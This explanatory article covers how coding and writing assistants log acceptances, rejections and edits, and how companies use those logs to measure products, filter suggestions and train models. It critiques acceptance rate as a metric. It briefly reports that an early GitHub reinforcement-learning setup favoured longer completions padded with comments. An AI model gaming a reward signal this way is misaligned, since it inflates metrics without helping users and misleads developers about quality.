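# Acceptance, rejection and user edits as feedback in coding and writing assistants

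## The record an assistant keeps of what users do with its suggestions

Coding and writing assistants are programs that propose text or code inside the file, message or document a person is working on. For example, GitHub Copilot completes code as a programmer types, and Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook drafts emails. Each runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and code. Anything the assistant offers for insertion is a suggestion. The user can accept, change, delete or ignore it, and the software can log much of what happens.

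Companies value this record partly because they can collect it without asking anyone to fill in a form. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, add that users edit a draft because they need the result themselves, whereas preference data usually come from annotators hired to compare two responses. That is a fair reason to take the record seriously, but the log holds only key presses, clicks and comparisons between versions of a text. An acceptance could be evidence that the tool saved time, that the code was good, that the user preferred it to the alternatives, or only that somebody pressed Tab. It is equally unclear what every other event in the log shows, and the answer may differ from one event to another.

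### One code suggestion, from opportunity to merge

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function to average a list of numbers, then pauses. Rules in the editor and in the assistant's plug-in flag this as an opportunity, a moment when a suggestion might be appropriate. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Copilot's logs from inside GitHub, gives an example of such a rule, that the cursor must not be in the middle of a word. The software can detect the cursor's position and the pause, but it can only guess that the programmer would welcome help.

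The plug-in sends the surrounding code to the model, which returns a line such as `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`. Often the programmer never sees this line, because they may have kept typing before it arrived or a filter may have held it back. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, only 31% of requests to the model led to a suggestion on the screen.

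If the line does appear, usually in grey after the cursor, the software logs it as shown. GitLab's *refactor(telemetry): Stop reporting show events for empty suggestions* corrected a plug-in that had wrongly logged empty responses as shown. Users may also not read a suggestion that is on the screen. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals, and the researchers later counted them separately.

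When a programmer presses Tab, the suggested line, shown in grey, becomes part of the file. The software detects a key press and an insertion, from which we can only infer that the programmer read the line, understood it and means to keep it. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which presumably doesn't make the developer more productive.

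Logs also differ in what they count as an acceptance. Microsoft's editor VS Code can record that a user accepted only a word or a line of a suggestion. GitHub counts copying a block of code as an acceptance if the user clicks the Copy button beside it, but not if they press Ctrl+C. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) counted a suggestion as accepted if the developer inserted it without requesting another.

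The programmer looks at the line again, notices that it will divide by zero if the list is empty, and adds a check. Software can compare the file with the text it inserted and measure the difference, for instance by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This measurement doesn't show the reason for the change, because fixing a bug, renaming a variable to suit one's taste and changing one's mind about the whole function can all leave the same sort of trace.

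Some logs also record whether accepted text is still there later. Ziegler and colleagues checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds and recorded whether it was unchanged or mostly unchanged, which they defined as an edit distance below 33%. They reasoned that users waste time both reading and deleting a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, while a long one that needs a few repairs may still have helped. The averages below cover 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022.

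| Event | Average per user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | |
| Shown | 1,872 | 14% of opportunities |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% of suggestions shown |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% of acceptances |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% of acceptances |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% of acceptances |

Fewer than two opportunities in a hundred ended in text that was still intact ten minutes later. More than a quarter of the accepted suggestions count as surviving only if small edits are allowed. The ten-minute limit is also arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues concede that the right waiting time is unclear, and they expect that after a while an accepted line becomes part of the code, so later changes to it have little to do with the assistant.

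After that, a single suggestion becomes harder to trace. The programmer commits the work, which means saving a set of changes as one step in the project's history. In many teams the commit then goes into a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that maintainers review and either merge or close. At this stage, automated tests usually run the code and check that it gives the expected results. If the merged change causes trouble, someone may revert it, which means undoing it with a later change.

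A team can see all of these events, but each applies to a whole change, which may contain hundreds of lines, some typed by hand and some suggested. A merge or revert is therefore weak evidence about a single suggestion, such as the line about averages. It is stronger evidence when a coding agent (an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes whole changes) wrote the entire pull request, because the maintainers' decision is then almost entirely about the agent's work. Even then, a maintainer can close a sound pull request because the project no longer needs it. GitHub's usage reports count the pull requests that its own agent creates.

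### Ignoring, typing on and pressing Escape

Programmers don't accept most of the suggestions they are shown, and these cases are harder to interpret than acceptances. The programmer may press Escape, type something different, click elsewhere or pause to think. Pressing Escape deliberately rejects the suggestion, but a programmer who keeps typing may simply have known what to write already.

Microsoft's published interface file for VS Code assistants lists three ways a suggestion can end. "Accepted" and "Rejected" both require an explicit action by the user, and everything else is "Ignored". For ignored suggestions, the interface also includes a marker for whether the user's typing disagreed with the suggestion and a field for any newer suggestion that replaced it.

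Other sources often drop these distinctions. De Moor and colleagues, who train classifiers on JetBrains logs, label a suggestion as negative whether the user ignored it or pressed Escape. They also count explicit cancellations separately, including mouse clicks and cursor movements, because they consider these likelier signs of frustration. The event schema that AWS publishes for its assistant Amazon Q Developer has the states accept, reject, discard and empty. In its *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, GitHub describes continued typing as ignoring the suggestion in the code editor but as rejecting it in a pull request description.

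A time limit can cause an assistant to record hesitation as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training set-up in which the plug-in reports "not accepted" whenever the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed 55 students in a programming course using a completion tool, and found that they took 12.2 seconds on average to do anything after seeing a suggestion. Beginners are probably slower than professionals, but a ten-second rule would have recorded many of these students as refusing suggestions they were still considering.

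The same study shows how much definitions can change a result. Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as accepted if the student pressed Tab and left it alone, or typed it out character by character, which a log of Tab presses would miss. If the student pressed Tab and immediately edited the text, they count a rejection. On average, each student accepted 18.4 suggestions, took and then edited 17.7, took and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The students therefore accepted about a quarter of what they saw. If the researchers had counted every press of Tab as an acceptance, the figure would have been close to half. Both figures are valid, but readers cannot compare the published rates of two products whose makers follow different rules.

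### An email draft

Drafting an email produces a shorter sequence. According to Microsoft, an Outlook user writes a prompt, selects Generate, asks for a new version if the draft is not right, selects Keep, edits the text and sends it.

Pressing Keep is even weaker evidence of approval than pressing Tab, its apparent counterpart. According to Microsoft's training material, users must keep a draft before they can edit it by hand or send it, and keeping one draft deletes all the others. Someone who finds the draft poor but repairable therefore has to press Keep, just as someone who finds it perfect does.

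Comparing the kept draft with the sent message gives more information. Misra and colleagues describe each case by the context (the prompt, the existing document and data such as the user's calendar), the assistant's response, and the user's edited version. If the user changes nothing, they call it an empty edit. An empty edit may mean that the draft was right or that the user was in a hurry, and email has no automated tests or maintainer to help tell which. The recipient may reply to the message, but that reply isn't an assessment of the drafting.

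### Three uses of the record

Companies use acceptances, rejections and edits to measure a product, decide when to show a suggestion and train the model, and a flaw in the record causes different problems for each use.

Measurement is the use of this record that best tolerates unreliable single events. GitHub gives its customers dashboards with the numbers of suggestions shown and accepted, and the acceptance rate, which is the share of shown suggestions that users accept. The *Application card* explains that GitHub also tries candidate models on segments of its users and compares acceptance rate, shown rate, edit quality and retention. If accidental Tab presses are equally common under the old model and the new one, the comparison may still be right. Coding agents have added more things to count. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* includes decisions to accept or reject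 an agent's edits, scores for how much of the accepted code survives, and the number of pull requests the agent opened. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on chat replies have a separate counter.

An assistant decides when to show a suggestion by predicting, from past events, how the user will respond to it. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found such a predictor inside GitHub Copilot. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes it as a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. JetBrains uses two classifiers. A trigger decides whether to call the language model, using 120 measurements such as typing speed, and a filter can then hide the model's output. In tests with between 157 and 278 users per programming language, the filter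 raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms. The share of all written characters that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, though with so few users this drop was not statistically significant.

A filter also leaves gaps in the data used to train the next filter, because users cannot accept or reject suggestions they never see. De Moor and colleagues have to switch off the existing classifiers to collect unbiased data for new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse, so they have much less training data for the filter than for the trigger.

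Training changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that chooses what to output, or whether to output anything, in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of good output, such as the emails that users finally sent, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. A preference pair is two responses to the same request, one marked as better. A reward is a number attached to an output, such as a positive number for an accepted suggestion and a negative one for a rejected suggestion. Reinforcement learning lets the policy try different outputs and adjusts it to raise the average reward. Misra and colleagues point out that a single edited email can serve all of these methods: the final text is an example to imitate, the draft and final text form a preference pair, and the amount of editing yields a penalty.

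Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, already trains the model behind its suggestion feature, Tab, on what users accept and reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor applies a similar method to its coding agent, Composer, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

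GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train its models on interaction data from Copilot's individual plans unless the user opted out. The data include outputs that the user accepted or modified, but exclude everything from business and enterprise customers, so people who program at work under a company licence are largely missing. The main exception is Microsoft's own staff, whose data GitHub had begun to use the year before. GitHub cited higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as evidence that the staff data had helped, so it used records of what users did both to train the models and to evaluate the result.

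## What the acceptance rate of code suggestions measures

GitHub cites higher acceptance rates, meaning that users accept a larger share of the suggestions they see, as evidence that its models have improved. Researchers have not agreed on a standard metric to compare with acceptance rate. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists 393 distinct metrics, and only 13 of them appear in more than four studies. Acceptance rate is one of the 13 and appears in six studies.

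### Other ways to count

Dividing accepted suggestions by suggestions shown leaves out the moments when the assistant offered nothing. Dividing by opportunities counts those moments, so an assistant that rarely makes suggestions scores low even if users accept all of them. Both measures count an accepted closing bracket the same as an accepted 20-line function. Accepted characters per hour gives longer suggestions more weight. It divides the total length of accepted suggestions by the hours the programmer was active in the editor.

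The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions that are still unchanged after a set time. Ziegler and colleagues used times from 30 seconds to ten minutes.

JetBrains' main metric is the "ratio of completed code", the number of characters inserted by code completion divided by all the characters written. According to *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), the inserted characters include those from the editor's older built-in completion as well as the language model's suggestions, so JetBrains can compare the editor with and without the AI feature.

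*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure at Google. Over four weeks in March 2025, accepted suggestions made up 28.7% of the characters that Google's programmers typed, pasted or accepted, not counting very large pastes. Excluding all pasted text raises the share to 70.6%. The two figures imply that nearly 60% of the characters in the first count were pasted, so a figure for the share of a company's code that AI writes means little unless readers know how the company treats pasted text.

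### The Copilot survey of 2022

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which of these measures best matches programmers' own sense of their productivity. They emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages, and received 2,047 responses (just under 12%) that they could match to usage logs. The 27% acceptance rate in the earlier table comes from these users' logs.

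Respondents rated 12 statements about topics such as finishing tasks faster, feeling less frustrated, staying in the flow and writing better code, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ziegler and colleagues averaged each person's answers into one score and calculated its correlation with each usage measure over four weeks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

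| Measure | Calculation | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, per suggestion shown | accepted and mostly unchanged ÷ shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted per opportunity | accepted ÷ opportunities | 0.22 |
| Accepted characters per hour | characters accepted ÷ active hours | 0.16 |
| Persistence rate, 30 seconds | unchanged ÷ accepted | 0.06 |
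| Persistence rate, 10 minutes | unchanged ÷ accepted | 0.00 |

Of the measures compared, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with how productive people felt, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24. Differences in acceptance rate therefore account for roughly 6% of the variation in how productive people felt (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

The weak result for persistence is also less decisive than it looks, because the persistence rate is divided by acceptances. Someone who accepts two suggestions in a month and keeps both gets a perfect score. When the researchers divided the number of mostly unchanged suggestions by the number shown, the correlation with the questionnaire answers was 0.23, about the same as for acceptance rate. Survival therefore adds little information about those answers once acceptance rate is known, but this doesn't show that survival is unimportant.

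Ziegler and colleagues were surprised by the result but suggest it arises because "coding is not typing". A suggestion that gives the programmer a template to rework may help as much as a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes, yet the template would score lower on a persistence measure. Another possibility is that people who like Copilot are readier both to press Tab and to agree with statements that praise it. The correlation would then partly reflect enthusiasm, and a survey matched to logs can't separate the two explanations.

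The researchers caution that they found only a correlation, for a single product running a single model. They warn that a tool could raise its acceptance rate and please its users without shortening their work. Testing for speed requires timing users against a comparison group. They also describe an easy way to inflate the rate. If an assistant cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other, one acceptance becomes two, while the number of rejections hardly changes. A team that tries to raise one overall figure may also neglect people who use less common programming languages, since they barely affect the average. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend the rate for jobs such as comparing small changes to a model, but not as the "singular and ultimate criterion of quality".

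A year later, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, and two co-authors were less cautious. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed the logs of 934,533 Copilot users and found that they accepted about 30% of suggestions on average, which it described as "representing real productivity gains". To link acceptance to higher output, the paper relied on the survey by Ziegler and colleagues. That survey is weak evidence for the link, because it found a correlation of only 0.24 between acceptance rate and users' opinions of their own productivity.

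### What moves the rate when the model stays the same

Experience is one influence on the acceptance rate. Dohmke and colleagues sorted developers by how active they had been on GitHub before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%. Dohmke and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers benefit more. That may be true, but these developers may also accept more suggestions because they work on more routine code, which is easier to predict, or because they are worse at spotting bad suggestions.

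Acceptance also rises as people use the tool longer. ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the same research, gives the average acceptance rate as 28.9% in the first three months and 32.1% in the next three, approaching 34% in the sixth month. Users probably learn when to trust Copilot and how to prompt it, but an average like this can also rise because people who find the tool useless stop using it.

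Programming language makes a larger difference in some companies. At Zoominfo, which sells data and software to sales teams, the acceptance rate ranged from about 14% to 32% depending on the language. It was around 30% for TypeScript, Java, Python and JavaScript, and lower for HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL. A team there could raise its rate by writing less HTML and CSS. In the Copilot survey, acceptance rate explained a small share of perceived productivity, and language accounted for only 17% of that share, so differences in language can't fully explain the correlation.

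Ziegler and colleagues also found that the acceptance rate varied over the week. Among Copilot users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The variation seems to come mostly from differences in who is coding, rather than from people being more relaxed at the weekend. Someone who normally programs only on weekdays accepts fewer suggestions than usual on an occasional Saturday. Once the researchers allowed for each user's habits, the time of the week had very little effect.

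Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, looked for such influences in about 66,000 log entries from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. For each suggestion, they recorded facts about the developer's recent habits, the project and the circumstances at that moment. They then kept only the facts for which the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions was statistically significant and more than trivial.

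Most of the factors that passed the test described the developer or the project. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions, had longer gaps between suggestions and usually received longer ones. They also tended to go to projects with higher past acceptance and less code before the cursor. The length of the particular suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code, the hour and whether it was a working day all failed the test. This doesn't contradict the weekend effect at GitHub, because a real gap of two percentage points could easily be too small to pass.

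The editor version was the only fact about the moment that passed, and unexpectedly, accepted suggestions came from older versions. The company told the researchers that editor versions corresponded to model versions, and that the model's training data had become outdated as code libraries changed. If so, the acceptance rate did reflect a real decline in the product in this case.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict acceptance from 12 of these facts, without reading the suggested code. It was right 97.3% of the time on later data. However, the published error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the network's accuracy was still 92.2%. The 66,000 entries came from only 113 developers at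 one company, so many are repeated observations of the same people, and the method may do worse elsewhere. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating acceptance as a judgment of the code, because acceptance can largely be predicted without reading the code.

### Long suggestions, short suggestions and partial credit

Zoominfo gave Copilot to more than 400 developers and used acceptance rate to help evaluate it. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) say they chose this measure because GitHub recommended it based on the 2022 survey. Over 26 days in late 2024, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines.

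If length made no difference to acceptance, the two percentages would be about equal. Dividing one by the other suggests that the average acceptance added only about 60% as many lines as the average suggestion contained. Developers may prefer short suggestions because they are quicker to check. They may also accept only the first line of a long suggestion, and Zoominfo's measure counts that as a full acceptance. Bakal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the measure counts accepting one line the same as accepting hundreds.

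They supplemented the logs with a survey, in which 90% of respondents said that Copilot shortened their tasks, by a median of 20%. Like the GitHub survey, this one measured what people believe. The company was tracking its usual software delivery metrics, but hadn't yet established whether Copilot had changed them.

A team that counts only acceptances can undervalue long suggestions, because accepting one counts the same as accepting a short one. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that when Meta added multi-line suggestions to its assistant, CodeCompose, they made up only 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. The share of keystrokes that the tool saved rose from 9% to 17%. Multi-line suggestions took longer to generate, so users often typed another character and dismissed them before they appeared.

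Users don't always keep the suggestions they accept, either. Ansible Lightspeed completes code for automating computer systems, and its users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls this very high rate misleading because users can delete or heavily rewrite what they accept. Counting only suggestions with less than 50% user edits brought the rate down to 49.1%.

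### When acceptance and the share of code disagree

In *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), JetBrains reports results for two versions of its completion feature. One runs a small model on the programmer's own computer, and the other sends requests to a cloud model about 40 times larger, from the Mellum family. The paper gives the ratio of completed code and the acceptance rate for nine languages or language groups, four of which show the range of outcomes.

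| Language | Ratio of completed code, local → cloud | Acceptance rate, local → cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25% → 39% | 26% → 34% |
| Java | 42% → 49% | 34% → 34% |
| PHP | 31% → 45% | 32% → 31% |
| Go | 37% → 46% | 42% → 38% |

The ratio of completed code, meaning the share of code supplied by completion, was higher with the larger cloud model than with the small model in all nine languages. The acceptance rate was higher in five, unchanged in two and lower in two. A Go team choosing by acceptance rate would have kept the small model, even though completion supplied a larger share of its code with the cloud model.

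Pavlichenko and colleagues don't separate the possible reasons. The cloud model may have inserted more text per acceptance or shown suggestions more often. They also don't report randomly assigning users to the two versions, so people who chose the cloud service may have been more inclined to use completion.

At Google, the share of code supplied by the model grew faster than the acceptance rate. In 2022 Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported a 25% acceptance rate for single-line completion, while the model supplied 2.6% of all code. By March 2025 the acceptance rate had reached 45% and the share of code 28.7%. The definitions of the share may not match exactly, but it grew faster partly because the average accepted suggestion grew from 21 characters to 62.

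Both of Google's acceptance rates exclude rejected suggestions that were on the screen for less than 750 milliseconds. Meta applied the same threshold when it reported a 22% rate for CodeCompose in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023). The threshold is sensible because users can't judge code they had no time to read, but it makes the rate higher than it would be if every display counted.

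### Raising the rate by showing less

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate without producing better suggestions if it withholds weak ones. Suppose it has 40 strong candidates and 60 weak ones, and programmers would accept each strong candidate with a probability of 60% and each weak one with a probability of 10%. The expected acceptance rate is 30% if the assistant shows all 100 candidates and 60% if it shows only the strong ones.

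| Policy | Shown | Accepted on average | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100 | 24 + 6 = 30 | 30% |
| Show only the strong candidates | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The acceptance rate doubles, but the number of accepted suggestions falls by a fifth. Acceptances per opportunity would also fall by a fifth, because the denominator is still 100 opportunities.

The assistant still shouldn't necessarily show everything, because the six extra acceptances come with 54 extra rejections, each of which may distract the programmer. If an acceptance saves *V* seconds and a rejection wastes *C* seconds, showing the weak candidates saves 6*V* seconds and wastes 54*C*, so it saves time overall only when *V* is more than nine times *C*. Logs of acceptances don't record either value. If an acceptance saves 10 seconds, the programmer ends up 33 seconds ahead when each rejection wastes half a second,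 and 48 seconds behind when each wastes two seconds.

GitHub made a trade of this kind with Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. Developers had complained of too many suggestions. GitHub tested the May 2025 release against the version then in use and found that the rate of showing suggestions fell by 18.8% and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). The same calculation for the November release gives a drop of about 4% in accepted suggestions. The trade still looks good, because users also hid suggestions less often after both releases. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate could have concluded that the May version helped people 23% more.

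Timing has a similar effect. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, nine developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions when the assistant responded to every keystroke, 15.4% when it waited for a fixed pause of about a second, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their recent behaviour. Acceptances fell from 267 in the first phase to 192 in the last, but the phases differed in length, so the counts don't show whether the developers got more or less help per day.

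Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, accused its rivals of exploiting all this. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post on the company's blog, argues that other assistants got higher rates partly by offering nothing when the cursor was in the middle of a line, where users accept less. He proposes characters per opportunity instead, which multiplies five quantities:

- the share of opportunities in which the assistant tries to make a suggestion
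- the share of those attempts that reach the user
- the acceptance rate
- the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces) per acceptance
- the average number of characters per token.

Codeium had an obvious interest in characters per opportunity, a metric on which it expected to beat its competitors, but its own tests are a useful example. A model with 60% more parameters raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points. However, characters per opportunity fell because the model was slower and too many of its suggestions arrived too late to be shown.

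Acceptance rate can probably be gamed, although Nick claims that nobody can do so. An assistant could pad its suggestions with comments that users accept along with the code they wanted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem, in which an early version of the company's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions and filled them with comments. According to the same post, GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate in Copilot, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code.

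At Google, Tabachnyk and colleagues tried to increase the share of code that comes from suggestions while keeping the acceptance rate steady, because they treat a falling rate as a sign of poor quality or annoyed users. They call both measures proxies for productivity, and they measure the productivity of Google's programmers separately.

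## Accepting suggested text in email and documents

Emails and documents have no automated tests to catch a bad suggestion, so a suggested sentence can stay in the final text even if it is vague, too warm or not quite what the writer meant. Most sentences can also be worded in many ways, so a writer may accept a wording they would not have chosen on their own.

### How Gmail Smart Compose chooses a suggestion

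Smart Compose, a feature of Google's email service Gmail, suggests the next few words while someone types a message. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee et al., 2019) describes how Google built it from about 8 billion English emails written by Gmail users, using four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. The model takes as input the words typed so far, the subject line, the date and time, the user's locale and, in a reply, the previous email. When a user starts a reply with "Y", the model suggests "You're welcome" if the previous email was "Thank you!" and "Yes please" if it was "Do you want tea?".

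Almost every keystroke in a Gmail draft sends a new request to the model, and Google wanted 90% of the responses within 60 milliseconds. The model builds several continuations word by word, keeping the most probable ones, until each reaches the end of the sentence or a length limit. Gmail shows the best continuation only if its confidence score passes a threshold.

The score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, long phrases would usually score lower, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the model gives a one-word continuation a probability of 70%, and the words of a three-word continuation 90%, 80% and 90% in turn. The longer phrase has a probability of only 65%, but averages about 87% per word, so it ranks higher if the score is a per-word average. Google first decided how often suggestions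 should appear, then set the threshold to match.

Google also suppressed some suggestions regardless of the model's confidence. After "I am meeting an investor next week", the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", but it suggested "her" when the sentence mentioned a nurse. Google then removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Acceptance data might never have revealed this problem, because a user meeting a male investor could have accepted "him".

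### Tests on old emails and on live users

Chen and colleagues first tested models on emails that people had already written, because trying every candidate model on real users would have been slow and expensive. Their measure, ExactMatch, counts a suggestion of *N* words as correct only if it is identical to the next *N* words of the real email. They adjusted the thresholds so that all the models made suggestions equally often and none could score well just by making fewer.

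One-word suggestions from one of the smaller models matched 85% of the time, two-word suggestions 52% and five-word suggestions 32%. A model with about four times as many parameters reached 44% for five words. Because most suggestions are short, its overall score was only slightly higher, at 67.7% against 67.0%. It also took about four times as long to produce a suggestion, and Google chose the faster type of model.

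For personalisation, Google gave each user a second, much simpler model, which learns which words tend to follow which others in the emails that the user sent over the past few months. Smart Compose blends the two models' probabilities for each next word:

*P*(final) = α × *P*(personal) + (1 − α) × *P*(global)

The blended model did best on old emails at α = 0.4. On one test account, the global model completed "Will this work for sm" with "small group?", while the blended model suggested "smartcompose?". After launch, personalisation raised the click-through rate, Google's version of the acceptance rate, by about 6% in relative terms. ExactMatch rose by about 10%.

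Both numbers rose, which is reassuring, but they measure different things. ExactMatch compares suggestions with what people wrote, while click-through records which suggestions they accepted.

### Keystrokes saved and text changed

Suppose Maya receives a contract by email and types "Thanks for this. I'll", and the assistant suggests "get back to you soon". If she was about to write exactly that, pressing Tab replaces 20 keystrokes with one, and her email is the same as it would have been without the assistant.

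Suppose instead that Maya was about to write "sign it by Friday", but she presses Tab because the suggestion seems good enough. She has still typed less, but her email no longer contains a deadline, and the person waiting for the contract may plan differently. The log is identical in both cases, with one suggestion shown, one accepted and 20 characters inserted. Checking whether the text survives doesn't distinguish them either, because Maya may send the email unchanged in both cases.

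ExactMatch is too strict here. It would mark "be in touch soon" as a failure if Maya had written "get back to you soon", even though she might not care which she sent. Acceptance is too lenient, because it would count the lost deadline as a success. Comparisons of meaning are looser than ExactMatch, but *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on evaluating writing assistants, finds that they miss changes in how certain the writer sounds or in which person or thing a sentence is about. It proposes checking a suggestion against an ordered list of reasons writers reject text.

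Separating the two cases properly requires knowing what the user would have written without the suggestion. Researchers can estimate this on average by comparing people who write with and without the assistant, but not for a single accepted suggestion. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) made this comparison for email replies on phones. People who could get AI suggestions for individual sentences finished about four seconds sooner than people without AI, well within the margin of error (from 28 seconds faster to 19 seconds slower). Their emails were nevertheless more similar to one another, which suggests that the suggestions changed what they wrote. When the AI drafted the whole reply, people saved about 70 seconds, and the emails were more similar still.

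Interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026) help explain how this happens. Participants watched replays of their own writing sessions and described noticing a suggestion, including it if they agreed with it, and then adapting it to their own views and experience. People can agree with many sentences they were not about to write. Suggestions also influenced writers who rejected them, so a rejection in the log doesn't mean the suggestion had no effect. Effort matters too, because accepting every suggestion is easy while judging each one takes work, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) points out.

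### A reward for text entry speed

Even when a suggestion matches what the user meant to type, saving keystrokes doesn't always save time, because the user has to look at the suggestion first. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, include this cost in a reward. After each character, their system either shows one of the language model's candidates or waits for the user to type more. For a suggestion of *L* characters, the rewards are:

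| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| System shows nothing | 0 |
| User accepts the suggestion | (1 − α)*L* − β |
| User ignores the suggestion | −α*L* − β |

One unit of reward is the time it takes to write one character. In these units, α is the penalty for reading a character (unrelated to the α in Smart Compose), and β is the fixed penalty for moving one's eyes to the suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues began with estimates of 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move the eyes and 521 to write a character, which give α ≈ 0.08 and β ≈ 0.12. Their estimate for writing is this slow because they had in mind a device that recognises handwriting from electrical signals in the muscles.

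With these values, a four-character suggestion earns about 3.6 if the user accepts it and loses about 0.4 if not. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward is *pL* − α*L* − β, which is positive when *p* is greater than α + β/*L*, or about 11% for four characters. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward can therefore show any suggestion whose probability of acceptance exceeds this threshold. This rule resembles Smart Compose's confidence threshold, except that the required probability falls as suggestions get longer.

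Chitnis and colleagues wanted to know whether a system that plans ahead could do better. Suppose a user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A short-sighted system may guess now and be wrong half the time. A far-sighted one can wait for the next letter, which settles the matter but leaves fewer characters to save. For two equally likely words of *n* letters that share their first *m*, the short-sighted system guesses and the far-sighted one waits when

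(1 − β) / (*n* − *m* + 1) < α < (0.5(*n* − *m*) − β) / (*n* − *m*)

Both systems guess when α is below the lower limit, because the penalty for a wrong guess is so small, and both wait when α is above the upper limit, because the penalty is so large. They differ only between these limits, which for "this" and "they" are about 0.29 and 0.44 with β at its starting value, far above the estimated α of 0.08. Across 500 common words, the two systems disagreed in only about 2% of situations, even with α set to the value most favourable to planning.

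The simulation results were equally discouraging. Chitnis and colleagues trained three reinforcement learning algorithms on sentences from text messages and Reddit, using a simulated user who makes no typing errors and accepts a suggestion only if it matches the sentence. The best algorithm received an average reward of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for a fixed confidence threshold of 30%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another algorithm saved the most characters but received a lower reward because it also showed more wrong suggestions.

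Chitnis and colleagues then raised α to 0.4, where planning should help in theory. One algorithm did improve when it could look ahead, from 2.65 to 3.14 after longer training, but it still scored below the simple threshold. They attribute the shortfall to the algorithm's inputs, which did not include the language model's probabilities.

In an experiment to measure how much suggestions slow typing, nine people typed 42 set sentences with and without suggestions, and the time taken for the same keystroke was compared between the two conditions. A suggestion delayed the next key by 21 milliseconds on average. The delay was about 9 milliseconds if the suggestion matched what the person was typing and 50 if it didn't. It did not grow with the length of the suggestion, which implies that α should be zero. People did not become less likely to accept suggestions as they saw more of them.

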